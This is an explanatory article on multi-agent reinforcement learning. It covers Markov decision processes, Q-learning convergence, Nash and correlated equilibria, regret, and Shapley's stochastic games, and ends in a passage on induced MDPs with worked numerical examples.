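# Stochastic games and non-stationarity in multi-agent reinforcement learning

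## One learner in a fixed environment, and several players in a fixed game

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It includes work on programs that play poker or Stratego, and a good deal of research on self-driving cars, which share the road with other drivers. The field's standard model is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In this model, several players act at the same time, and their actions together determine each player's reward and the situation they all face next.

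The rules of a stochastic game are fixed, but each player's environment changes because the other players are learning too. A move that once worked well may lose after opponents adjust to it. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Most of the theory about single learners assumes a fixed environment, and Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in their survey of the theory, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count the loss of that assumption among the field's basic difficulties.

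Shapley's model combines two simpler ones: the Markov decision process, in which a single agent acts across many states, and the matrix game, in which several players act in a single state.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of one agent that makes decisions in sequence. It has five ingredients:

- a set of states $s$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $a$;
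- transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each such step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

For example, a factory machine can be in one of two states, working or broken. Each day the operator runs it slow or fast. A slow run earns 1 and never breaks the machine. A fast run earns 2 but breaks the machine half the time, and a broken machine never earns anything again.

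A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same total for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always running slow has a value of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, while always running fast has a value of only about 3.6. With $\gamma = 0.5$, later rewards count for less, and always running fast has the higher value (about 2.7, against 2 for slow) even though it wrecks the machine.

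The best achievable Q-values, $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q^*(s',b)\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $b$ ranges over the actions available in the next state, and $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the best action in the next state. For the working machine at $\gamma = 0.9$, running slow has value $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ and running fast has value $2 + 0.9 \times (\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 0) = 6.5$.

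The equation has exactly one solution, even though $Q^*$ appears on both sides. Starting from a table of guesses, replacing each entry with the right-hand side multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so repeating this drives the error to zero. An agent that has $Q^*$ can act optimally by taking the action with the largest entry in each state, so some optimal policy never changes over time and never randomises. Neither property is guaranteed when there are other players.

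### Q-learning and the conditions behind it

An operator who knew the transition probabilities could solve the Bellman equation by that repeated substitution. Reinforcement learning is for the case where she does not know them. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in his 1989 thesis, starts from a table of arbitrary Q-values and corrects one entry per step. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in state $s'$, the agent sets

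$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

and leaves every other entry alone. The step size $\alpha$ is the weight on the new evidence.

Suppose the table already has the right value, 10, for running slow. A fast run that breaks the machine gives a target (the term in square brackets) of 2, and one that does not gives $2 + 9 = 11$. Neither is the right value for running fast, but their average, 6.5, is. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) generalizes this by writing each update as one step of the Bellman equation plus noise that averages to zero. Whether the method works depends on whether the noise cancels out over many updates.

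*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that the entries in a Q-learning table converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the table has a separate entry for each state and action, and certain other conditions hold.

The step sizes must shrink at the right rate. For each state-action pair, the step sizes used on visits to that pair must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit meets both conditions. With a constant step size of 0.1, the squares add up to infinity, and the entry for a fast run would keep fluctuating forever as updates moved it toward 2 or 11. With a step size of $1/n^2$, the step sizes add up to a finite number, and the corrections shrink so fast that the table can stay near its inaccurate early entries.

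The agent must also visit every state-action pair infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan concede that this is a strong requirement, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, point out that the step-size rule already implies it, since step sizes no larger than 1 can add up to infinity only if there are infinitely many of them. The usual way to meet the requirement is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best, but takes a random one with some small probability ε. Random actions don't help if the environment has a trap, such as the broken machine. After the first breakdown the learner never sees a working machine again, and learning stops unless someone replaces the machine and starts a new episode.

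Finally, the transition and reward probabilities must stay the same for the whole of learning. This one is easy to miss. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent statement of the theorem, lists endless visits, bounded rewards and the step-size rule as its assumptions. Fixed probabilities are missing from the list only because the definition of an MDP includes them: $P$ and $R$ carry no time index. Yet the proof leans on them heavily. Watkins and Dayan compare the learner's table with an artificial process that replays the agent's recorded experience, and this process comes to match the real one because every record, old or new, is a fair sample of the same probabilities. If the machine's chance of breaking drifted from one half to one tenth, the old records would describe a machine that no longer exists. **Fixed transition and reward probabilities are the condition that other learners remove.**

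The convergence result is well established when its conditions hold. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives a proof, verified by the proof checker Lean, for finite MDPs and a fixed exploration policy. Zhang wrote it because convergence proofs in this field are delicate, and he cites a peer-reviewed paper with an erratum acknowledging that a major result was entirely wrong. The guarantee depends on storing the values in a look-up table. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other ways of storing them, which include neural networks.

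### Matrix games and Nash equilibrium

A matrix game, which game theorists also call a normal-form or strategic-form game, has several players and no states. Each player has a finite set of actions, and all players choose at once. The list of their choices, called the joint action, determines each player's payoff, and the game then ends.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The Matcher wins a penny if the sides match, and the Mismatcher wins it if they differ. The table gives the Matcher's payoff first.

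| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Matcher: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A player's best response is a strategy that earns them the most given the other players' strategies. If the Mismatcher plays heads, the Matcher's best response is heads. The Mismatcher's best response to that is tails, the Matcher's best response to tails is tails, and the Mismatcher's best response to that is heads, which starts the cycle again. So for any pair of definite choices, one player would earn more by switching.

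A mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, solves this problem. If the Matcher shows heads with probability $p$ and the Mismatcher with probability $q$, the Matcher expects to earn $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. If $q$ is even slightly above one half, the Matcher's best response is to show heads every time. If $q$ is exactly one half, the Matcher expects to earn zero for any $p$, so every strategy is a best response. When both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy.

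A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided players may randomize over their actions. He also noted that in zero-sum games such as matching pennies, where two players' payoffs cancel, all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, but that this need not hold in other games. One equilibrium can be much better than another in general-sum games, where payoffs are unrestricted, and even in identical-interest games, where all players share one payoff.

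"The optimal policy" has a definite meaning in an MDP, but in a game a player's best choice depends on what the other players do. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021) observe in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that finding the best strategy against another decision-maker is therefore not, in general, a well-defined optimisation problem.

### The traffic light

A Nash equilibrium requires players to randomise independently, and that can be costly. Roth (2017), in *Correlated Equilibria*, illustrates this with two drivers who meet at a crossing:

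| | Driver 2: stop | Driver 2: go |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: stop** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Driver 1: go** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

This game has two Nash equilibria without randomness, in which one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each driver waits with probability 100/101. This equilibrium is fair, but each driver's expected payoff is zero, and they crash about once in ten thousand meetings.

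The drivers do better with a traffic light that shows green to Driver 1 and red to Driver 2 half the time, and the reverse the other half. Each driver then earns one half on average, and they never crash. No pair of independent strategies can produce this pattern, because drivers who each sometimes go, independently of each other, will sometimes go at the same time.

Obeying the light is also in each driver's own interest. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, so going would lose 100. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so going earns 1 and stopping earns 0. A distribution over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium if each player, after seeing its signal, does best to follow it when the others follow theirs. Robert Aumann defined the concept in 1974.

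A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial defined in 1978, asks for less. Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, explains the difference as one of timing: each player decides whether to follow the signal before seeing it, and the only alternative is to commit to one action regardless. In symbols, a distribution $D$ over joint actions is a CCE if, for every player $i$ and every fixed action $a_i'$,

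$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\left[r_i(a)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\left[r_i(a_i', a_{-i})\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the player's payoff and $a_{-i}$ is what the others do. The traffic light passes easily. Following it earns 0.5, always stopping earns 0, and always going earns −49.5.

The weaker test allows a player to follow a recommendation that it would do better to ignore. Roth gives a game with actions A, B and C, in which both players get 1 if they both choose A or both choose B, −1 if one chooses A and the other B, −1.1 if both choose C, and 0 otherwise. If a referee calls out the same action to both players, picked uniformly at random, following the referee earns each player 0.3 on average. A player who instead commits in advance to A or B, while the other follows the referee, earns 0 on average, and one who commits to C earns less, so following the referee is a CCE. But a player who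 hears "C" would get 0 instead of −1.1 by switching to A or B. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE, but the converses are false.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a weaker notion than a Nash equilibrium, but it is easier to compute. *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) reviews the proofs that finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players, is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD, for which researchers widely believe no fast algorithm exists. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception. Linear programming finds a CCE in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Players can also reach a CCE by following simple learning rules.

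### Regret in repeated games

Suppose the same players play the same matrix game $T$ times. A player's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best single action, played every time, would have earned against the same moves by the others:

$$\text{Regret}_i(T) = \max_{a_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ r_i(a_i', a_{-i}^t) - r_i(a^t) \right]$$

Here $a^t$ is the joint action in round $t$. Suppose that in 100 rounds of matching pennies the Mismatcher showed heads 60 times and the Matcher matched 50 times, for a total payoff of zero. Always showing heads would have earned the Matcher $60 - 40 = 20$, so the Matcher's regret is 20, or 0.2 per round. This comparison holds the Mismatcher's 100 moves fixed, although a real opponent would soon have noticed that the Matcher always showed heads.

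A learning rule has vanishing average regret, or "no regret", if regret divided by $T$ falls to zero or below as $T$ grows, whatever the other players do. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999) note in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* that fictitious play does not have this property. In fictitious play, a player always chooses a best response to the opponent's past frequencies. In matching pennies, an opponent who works out the rule can predict every move and win every round, while always playing the better of the two actions would at least have broken even. Smoother rules do have no regret. A typical one keeps a weight on each action, cuts the weight whenever that action would have done badly, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights.

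**If every player of a repeated matrix game has vanishing average regret, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCE).** Barakat traces this classical result to James Hannan's work in 1957. "Average play" is the fraction of rounds in which each joint action occurred. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since a player's average regret is what it would have gained against average play by committing to one fixed action, and a CCE is a distribution over joint actions in which no player has such a gain. A stronger form of regret, which also lets a player swap one action for another wherever it occurred, leads to correlated equilibria. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell gave a rule of this kind, "regret-matching", whose average play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

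The theorem holds even if the players don't know each other's payoffs or intend to cooperate. But it guarantees only that the record of play approaches a set of equilibria, some of them poor, rather than any particular one. It doesn't establish whether the strategies in use at any moment settle down.

### Sample complexity

Convergence in the limit does not bound how long learning takes. Sample complexity is the number of steps or episodes of experience that a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy, usually with a stated probability. The operator needs roughly a hundred fast runs to estimate the machine's chance of breaking to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and roughly ten thousand to estimate it to within 0.01. In general, ten times the precision requires about a hundred times the data. In an MDP, sample complexity also grows with the number of states and actions, and with how far ahead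 the agent must look. Many results therefore use episodes of a fixed length, the horizon $H$, instead of discounting.

According to Roth, if every player in a matrix game with payoffs between 0 and 1 has $k$ actions and uses a standard no-regret rule, about $4\ln(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to bring average play within $\varepsilon$ of a CCE. This bound does not depend on the number of players, and for two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is 277 rounds. It assumes that players learn after each round what each of their actions would have earned. Players who see only their own payoff need more rounds.

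The Q-learning guarantee requires fixed transition probabilities, and the regret guarantee covers only a game with a single state. What guarantees remain when several learners share an environment whose next state depends on all their actions?

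## The stochastic game: definition, values and equilibria

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) defines a game that moves between states and solves the two-player zero-sum case. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general model of a game that unfolds over time. Shapley's theorem and later work establish what good play is in such a game and when it exists, but whether learners can find it is a separate and harder question.

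### The model

A stochastic game has the following ingredients:

- players, numbered 1 to $n$;
- a finite set $S$ of states;
- for each player $i$, a finite set $A_i$ of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, where $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the joint action;
- for each player $i$, a reward $r_i(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1.

A stochastic game is the tuple $(S, A_1, \dots, A_n, P, r_1, \dots, r_n, \gamma)$. A joint action replaces the single agent's action in an MDP, and each player has its own reward.

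Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) describe one step of play in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. All players see the current state $s$, and each chooses an action without seeing the others' choices. The players then observe the joint action $a$, player $i$ receives $r_i(s,a)$, and the next state is drawn from $P(\cdot|s,a)$. Play then continues from the new state. Each choice affects both the current reward and the next state, so a player may benefit from giving up some reward now to reach a better state later.

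Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, described $n$ firms competing for a market. Their situation next period depends partly on chance and partly on what all of them do this period, so each firm has to weigh its profit this period against the market it will compete in next period.

The matching game is about the smallest nontrivial stochastic game. In state $s$, two players each pick heads or tails. If they match, player 2 pays player 1 one unit and play stays in $s$. If they don't, nobody pays anything and the game ends. The discount factor is 1/2.

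| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | pays 1, stay in $s$ | pays 0, game ends |
| **Player 1: tails** | pays 0, game ends | pays 1, stay in $s$ |

Formally, "the game ends" means that play moves to a second state, where all rewards are zero and every joint action leads back to the same state. Game theorists call such a state absorbing.

A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, can use the whole history of play. In the matching game, for example, a player's policy could be to show whatever the opponent showed last time. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. In the matching game, a stationary policy is a single number, the probability of heads in $s$.

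The set of history-dependent policies is infinite-dimensional. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that Nash's existence theorem, which covers games with finitely many actions, therefore does not apply directly to stochastic games. Stochastic games need a separate proof that an equilibrium exists.

### Special cases

A stochastic game with one player is an MDP. Neyman notes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that a player also faces an MDP when all the other players follow fixed stationary policies. If the game has only one state, the players repeat the same matrix game, which is the setting of the regret results.

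If all players have the same reward function, the game is cooperative. A single controller who chose the whole joint action would then face an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic stationary joint policy is optimal. The game is still difficult because there can be many joint actions and the agents need to coordinate. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, and if several joint policies are optimal, the agents must all settle on the same one.

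Turn-based games, such as chess, also fit the model. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* describes them as games in which each state has an owner, and only the owner chooses an action there. Players need to randomise only when they choose simultaneously. When only one player moves in a state, the matrix game there has a single row or column, so the mover can take the best entry.

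### Discounted and finite-horizon games

In the discounted version of the game, play goes on forever and player $i$ maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_i(s_t, a_t)$. Attia and Oliu-Barton note that discounting can also represent a chance that play stops. A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance of stopping after every step, so the game lasts ten steps on average. Shapley's own model had no discount factor, but every joint action in every state had some chance of ending the game. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, shows that this keeps the totals finite: if the chance of stopping is always at least $\sigma$ and no reward exceeds $R$ in absolute value, no player can expect to win or lose more than $R/\sigma$.

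In the finite-horizon version, play lasts exactly $H$ steps and rewards are usually undiscounted. Renault (2015), in *Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, proves that two-player zero-sum games have stationary optimal policies when they are discounted, but guarantees only Markov optimal policies when the horizon is finite.

One of Renault's examples shows why, with the actions relabelled here as "wait" and "jump". If both players wait, player 2 pays nothing and they choose again. If exactly one jumps, player 2 pays player 1 one unit at that step and at every later step. If both jump, player 2 never pays anything. The matrix game at each step is easy to solve, and the answer changes with the time left:

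| Steps left | Probability that each player waits |
|---|---|
| 3 | 21/34 ≈ 0.62 |
| 2 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| 1 | 1/2 |

A jump locks in a payoff for all the remaining steps, so the optimal mixture depends on how many steps remain, and an optimal player has to keep track of that number. In the discounted version with $\gamma = 1/2$, each player waits with probability 0.586 at every step, because the game ahead is always the same.

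A finite-horizon game becomes stationary if the state includes the step number. Many papers on sample complexity also let the rewards and transition probabilities differ from step to step within an episode. Those probabilities still count as fixed because they are the same in every episode and do not depend on what the agents have learned.

### Shapley's theorem for two-player zero-sum games

Suppose two players' rewards sum to zero, so $r_2 = -r_1$. Player 1's reward for each joint action then determines player 2's.

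A single zero-sum matrix game has a value. This is the amount that player 1 can secure on average, whatever player 2 does, and that player 2 can stop player 1 from exceeding. For a matrix $M$ with entries $m_{ij}$,

$$\text{val}[M] = \max_x \min_y \sum_{i,j} x_i\, m_{ij}\, y_j = \min_y \max_x \sum_{i,j} x_i\, m_{ij}\, y_j$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the players' mixed strategies. The second equality is John von Neumann's minimax theorem. For a two-by-two matrix with some positive number $c$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the value is $c/2$. If player 1 shows heads with probability $p$, the expected payment is $pc$ against heads and $(1-p)c$ against tails, and the smaller of the two is largest at $p = 1/2$.

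**One step with continuation values.** Imagine that the players already know what the rest of the game is worth to player 1 from each state. Call these numbers $V(s')$. Then today's decision in state $s$ is an ordinary matrix game, in which the entry for joint action $a$ is

$$M_V(s)[a] = r_1(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Each entry is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. In the matching game, the value is 0 once the game has ended, so the entry is $1 + V/2$ for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

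**The value operator.** The players don't know $V$, of course. Shapley's move was to define an operator $T$ that takes any guess $V$ and returns the values of the matrix games built from it:

$$(TV)(s) = \text{val}\left[M_V(s)\right]$$

This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with "val" in place of the maximum. The true values have to satisfy $V = TV$. For the matching game the equation is

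$$V = \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac{V}{2}\right)$$

which gives $V = 2/3$.

The contraction relies on the fact that changing every entry of a matrix by at most $d$ changes its value by at most $d$. Suppose each entry of a matrix $B$ is within $d$ of the corresponding entry of $C$. Player 1's optimal mixture for $C$ earns at least $\text{val}[C]$ in $C$ whatever player 2 does, so it earns at least $\text{val}[C] - d$ in $B$. Swapping the two matrices gives the bound in the other direction.

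Now compare the matrix games built from two guesses, $V$ and $W$. The immediate rewards are identical. The entries differ only by $\gamma$ times a weighted average of the gaps between $V$ and $W$, which cannot exceed $\gamma$ times the largest gap. So

$$\max_s |(TV)(s) - (TW)(s)| \le \gamma \max_s |V(s) - W(s)|$$

As with the Bellman equation, it follows that $V = TV$ has exactly one solution, usually written $V^*$, and that applying $T$ repeatedly from any starting guess converges to it. In Shapley's original version, the game stops with probability at least $\sigma$ at each step, and $1 - \sigma$ takes the place of $\gamma$.

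This repetition is called value iteration. Starting from 0, the matching game gives 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656, which are the discounted values of the game cut off after one, two and three rounds. The error falls by a factor of four per iteration, rather than the guaranteed two, because under even mixing the game continues to another round with probability only one half. With $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in the error takes about 230 iterations.

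**Why stationary policies are optimal.** It remains to show that $V^*$ is what the players can actually secure. Let player 1 use, in every state, an optimal mixture for the matrix game $M_{V^*}(s)$. By the definition of the value, whatever player 2 does at that step,

$$\text{expected reward now} + \gamma \times \text{expected } V^*(\text{next state}) \ge V^*(\text{current state})$$

Applying this inequality repeatedly over $t$ steps shows that player 1's expected discounted reward over those steps, plus $\gamma^t$ times the expected $V^*$ of the state reached, is at least $V^*$ of the starting state. The $\gamma^t$ term goes to zero as $t$ grows, because $V^*$ is bounded. So player 1 can guarantee an expected discounted reward of at least $V^*(s)$ from every starting state $s$. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that player 2 can keep player 1 from getting more than $V^*(s)$.

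Neither player gains from memory. Player 1's policy depends only on the current state, and its guarantee holds against every policy player 2 might use, including those that depend on the whole history.

In the matching game both players toss a fair coin in every round. We can check the answer directly. If player 1 tosses a fair coin, the chance of a match is one half whatever player 2 does. The game reaches round $t$ (counting from 0) with probability $(1/2)^t$, and that round has discount $(1/2)^t$ and expected payment 1/2, so the expected discounted total is $\tfrac12(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots) = \tfrac23$.

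As in matching pennies, player 1 has to play randomly to do well, since player 2 could answer constant heads with tails and pay nothing. Tossing a coin guarantees player 1 an expected 2/3, but it earns no more than that against an opponent who always shows heads. A player who noticed the habit and always showed heads too would earn $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$.

The same operator can be applied to a table of values for joint actions instead of states. In the matching game, the table has 4/3 for each match and 0 for each mismatch. The minimax-Q algorithm estimates such a table from experience.

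### Equilibria in general-sum games

When the players' rewards don't sum to zero, or there are more than two players, there is no single value to secure, so the natural goal is a Nash equilibrium. Fink proved that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. Takahashi (1964) extended the result with a closely related proof in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*.

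Fink's proof starts from a list of stationary policies, one for each player. If all players but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining player faces an MDP, whose optimal values are unique by the usual contraction argument. That player's best responses are the policies that use, in each state, a mixed action attaining those values. Combining these across players gives a set of best responses to the original list. The set is convex, since any mixture of best responses is itself a best response, and it varies regularly enough with the list for Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to apply. The theorem guarantees that some list belongs to its own set of best responses, and that list is a Nash equilibrium.

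Fink let each player have its own discount factor. Takahashi used stopping probabilities, as Shapley had, and allowed infinitely many actions as long as the action sets are compact and the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions.

In a stationary equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to a policy that depends on past play. A player whose opponents are stationary faces an MDP, and some stationary policy is always optimal in an MDP. But non-stationary equilibria may also exist. Players who remember the past can punish each other for earlier behaviour, and the threat of punishment can sustain outcomes that no stationary equilibrium produces.

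Economists call stationary equilibria of this kind Markov perfect equilibria. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* mentions applications to advertising, pricing, fisheries and game-playing AI.

The theorem establishes that an equilibrium exists but gives no way to find it, and computing one is hard in general. Shapley's iteration doesn't carry over. Ozdaglar and colleagues give the reason: at each state the operator would need "the value" of a general-sum matrix game, and there may be several. Take a game with one state in which two players share a reward. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. With $\gamma = 0.9$ there are three stationary equilibria:

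| Both players' policy | Value to each player |
|---|---|
| Always A | 20 |
| Always B | 10 |
| A with probability 1/3 | about 6.7 |

All three equilibria satisfy the definition. A player in the "always B" equilibrium who switches to A alone gets nothing, even though both players would do better if they switched together. A rule for picking one equilibrium at every state would make the iteration well defined, but the chosen payoffs could then jump after a tiny change in the continuation values, and the contraction argument fails if they do.

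With a finite horizon, the existence of an equilibrium is simpler to prove. We start at the last step and pick any Nash equilibrium of the matrix game in each state. We then use its payoffs as continuation values for the step before, and work backwards. This gives an equilibrium in Markov policies, though which one we get depends on the Nash equilibria we picked.

### Games without discounting

These proofs rely heavily on discounting, which is artificial for some problems. A player may care about the average reward over a very long game without knowing its exact length. Such a player would want one policy that does nearly as well as possible in every sufficiently long game. In zero-sum games, the amount that both players can secure in this sense, up to an arbitrarily small error, is called the uniform value.

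The Big Match, a game Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, shows how hard this can be. Each day player 2 chooses heads or tails and player 1 tries to guess which. Player 1 gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If player 1 guesses tails, play goes on to the next day. If player 1 guesses heads, that day's payoff repeats forever.

Player 2 can hold the average to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin. In the discounted game, player 1 can guarantee at least 1/2 with a stationary policy that guesses heads with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is 1/101 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This probability shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so no single policy of this form works for all long games.

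No stationary policy guarantees player 1 anything close to the value of the game. If player 1 guesses heads with any fixed positive probability, player 2 shows tails every day, and eventually a wrong guess freezes the payoff at 0. If player 1 never guesses heads, player 2 shows heads every day, and the payoff is 0 every day. A policy that depends only on the date doesn't help either, because player 2 can show tails until player 1 is very unlikely ever to guess heads again, and heads from then on.

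David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved the game in 1968 with a policy that remembers. Renault gives a version of it. Let $m$ be the number of times player 2 has shown tails minus the number of times player 2 has shown heads. Player 1 guesses heads with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m + M + 1)^2}$$

for some fixed whole number $M$. If player 2 has mostly shown tails, player 1 has been earning well by guessing tails, and the risky guess becomes rarer. If player 2 has mostly shown heads, player 1 has been earning little, but the risky guess has become more likely to pay off, and player 1 makes it more often. Over $T$ days this earns at least $\frac{M}{2(M+1)} - \frac{M}{2T}$ per day on average. With $M = 9$, player 1 starts by guessing heads one time in a hundred, and secures at least 0.445 a day over 1,000 days.

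Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, announced that a result known for the Big Match holds for every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. For every margin $\varepsilon > 0$, each player has a single policy that secures the value to within $\varepsilon$ in all games longer than some number of steps $N$, from any starting state. This value is the limit that Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg found in 1976 for the discounted values, rescaled to averages per step, as the discount factor approaches 1. To secure it to within $\varepsilon$, a player follows the stationary optimal policy of a discounted game but keeps changing the discount factor. Player 1 raises it after good payoffs and lowers it after bad ones.

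The near-optimal policies need memory and information, which matters for learning. Renault notes that if player 1 cannot see player 2's actions at all, the Big Match has no uniform value. Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* gives the general condition that players must see their payoffs, and that seeing them is sufficient. In the discounted game, by contrast, a player who knows the rules needs to see only the state.

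Less is known about undiscounted games in which rewards don't sum to zero. The main question is whether they have a uniform equilibrium, one that stays close to an equilibrium in every long enough game. Solan's *Uniform Equilibrium* reports that one exists for two players and for several special classes of games with more players. Solan's web page of *open problems* still listed the general question in September 2025.

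### What the model assumes

All players in a stochastic game see the state, and Sorin attributes the simplicity of the theory to this fact. Because the state is public, the players agree on which matrix game they are in and on what each continuation is worth, which allows Shapley's operator to work one state at a time.

In many real problems, players can't see the full state. A poker player sees only some of the cards, and a self-driving car can't see around a lorry. A partially observable stochastic game is a more general model in which each player receives only a private observation of the state. The standard method for a single agent with a hidden state is to treat its probabilities over the possible states as the state and solve the resulting MDP. This fails with several agents because each has seen different things, and what one should do depends on what it thinks the others believe.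 The current observation is then not enough for good play, so policies have to use the history. Actions can also reveal private information. A poker player who bets high only with strong cards gives them away, so playing well includes sometimes not acting on what one knows.

Some of the results above fail in this setting. Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem guarantees that the value approaches a limit as the players become more patient when everyone sees the state, but Renault's notes include a game with a hidden state in which it doesn't. With a continuum of states, even discounted games can lack a stationary equilibrium.

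The model also assumes that players move at the same time, which restricts it little because turn-taking is a special case. It assumes fixed rules too, meaning that **the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ depend only on the state and the joint action**, not on the stage, the players' skill or what any of them has learned. Sorin mentions models in which the transitions vary with the stage, but even in those models the players' learning does not change them.

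The matching game's table never changes. A match always keeps play in $s$, and a mismatch always ends the game. But if player 2 stops tossing a coin and shows tails every time, the chance that the game ends when player 1 shows heads rises from one half to one. If player 1 could not see player 2's coin, they could not tell this from a change in the rules.

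## What one agent faces when the others change their policies

In the matching game, player 2's coin affects player 1 only through the probabilities of each reward and next state. Those probabilities define a single-agent decision problem for player 1, which stays fixed until player 2 learns and changes its policy.

### The induced MDP

Suppose every player except player $i$ follows a fixed Markov policy, and let $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)$ be the probability that the others choose actions $a_{-i}$ in state $s$. Player $i$ has to choose before seeing those actions, so what matters is the average of the game's transitions and rewards over them:

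$$P_i(s'|s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

$$R_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

Both depend only on the state and on player $i$'s own action, so they define an ordinary MDP, called the induced MDP. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) defines one for each player in each episode and notes that a Markov policy has the same value in the induced MDP as in the game. A best response is therefore an optimal policy of the induced MDP. In a stationary Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is optimal in the MDP that the others induce.

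In the matching game, a match pays player 1 one unit and play continues, a mismatch ends the game, and the discount factor is 1/2. If player 2 shows heads with probability $q$ in every round, the induced MDP is:

| Player 1's action | Expected reward | Chance that play continues |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $q$ | $q$ |
| Tails | $1-q$ | $1-q$ |

Always showing heads has a value $V$ that satisfies $V = q + \tfrac12 qV$, so $V = 2q/(2-q)$. At $q = 0.9$ this is 1.64, and at $q = 0.1$ it is 0.11. The optimal Q-values swap places:

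| | $q = 0.9$ | $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Q^*(s,\text{heads})$ | 1.64 | 0.18 |
| $Q^*(s,\text{tails})$ | 0.18 | 1.64 |

(The entry for heads at $q = 0.1$ is 0.18 and not 0.11 because $Q^*$ assumes that player 1 switches to tails in the next round.)

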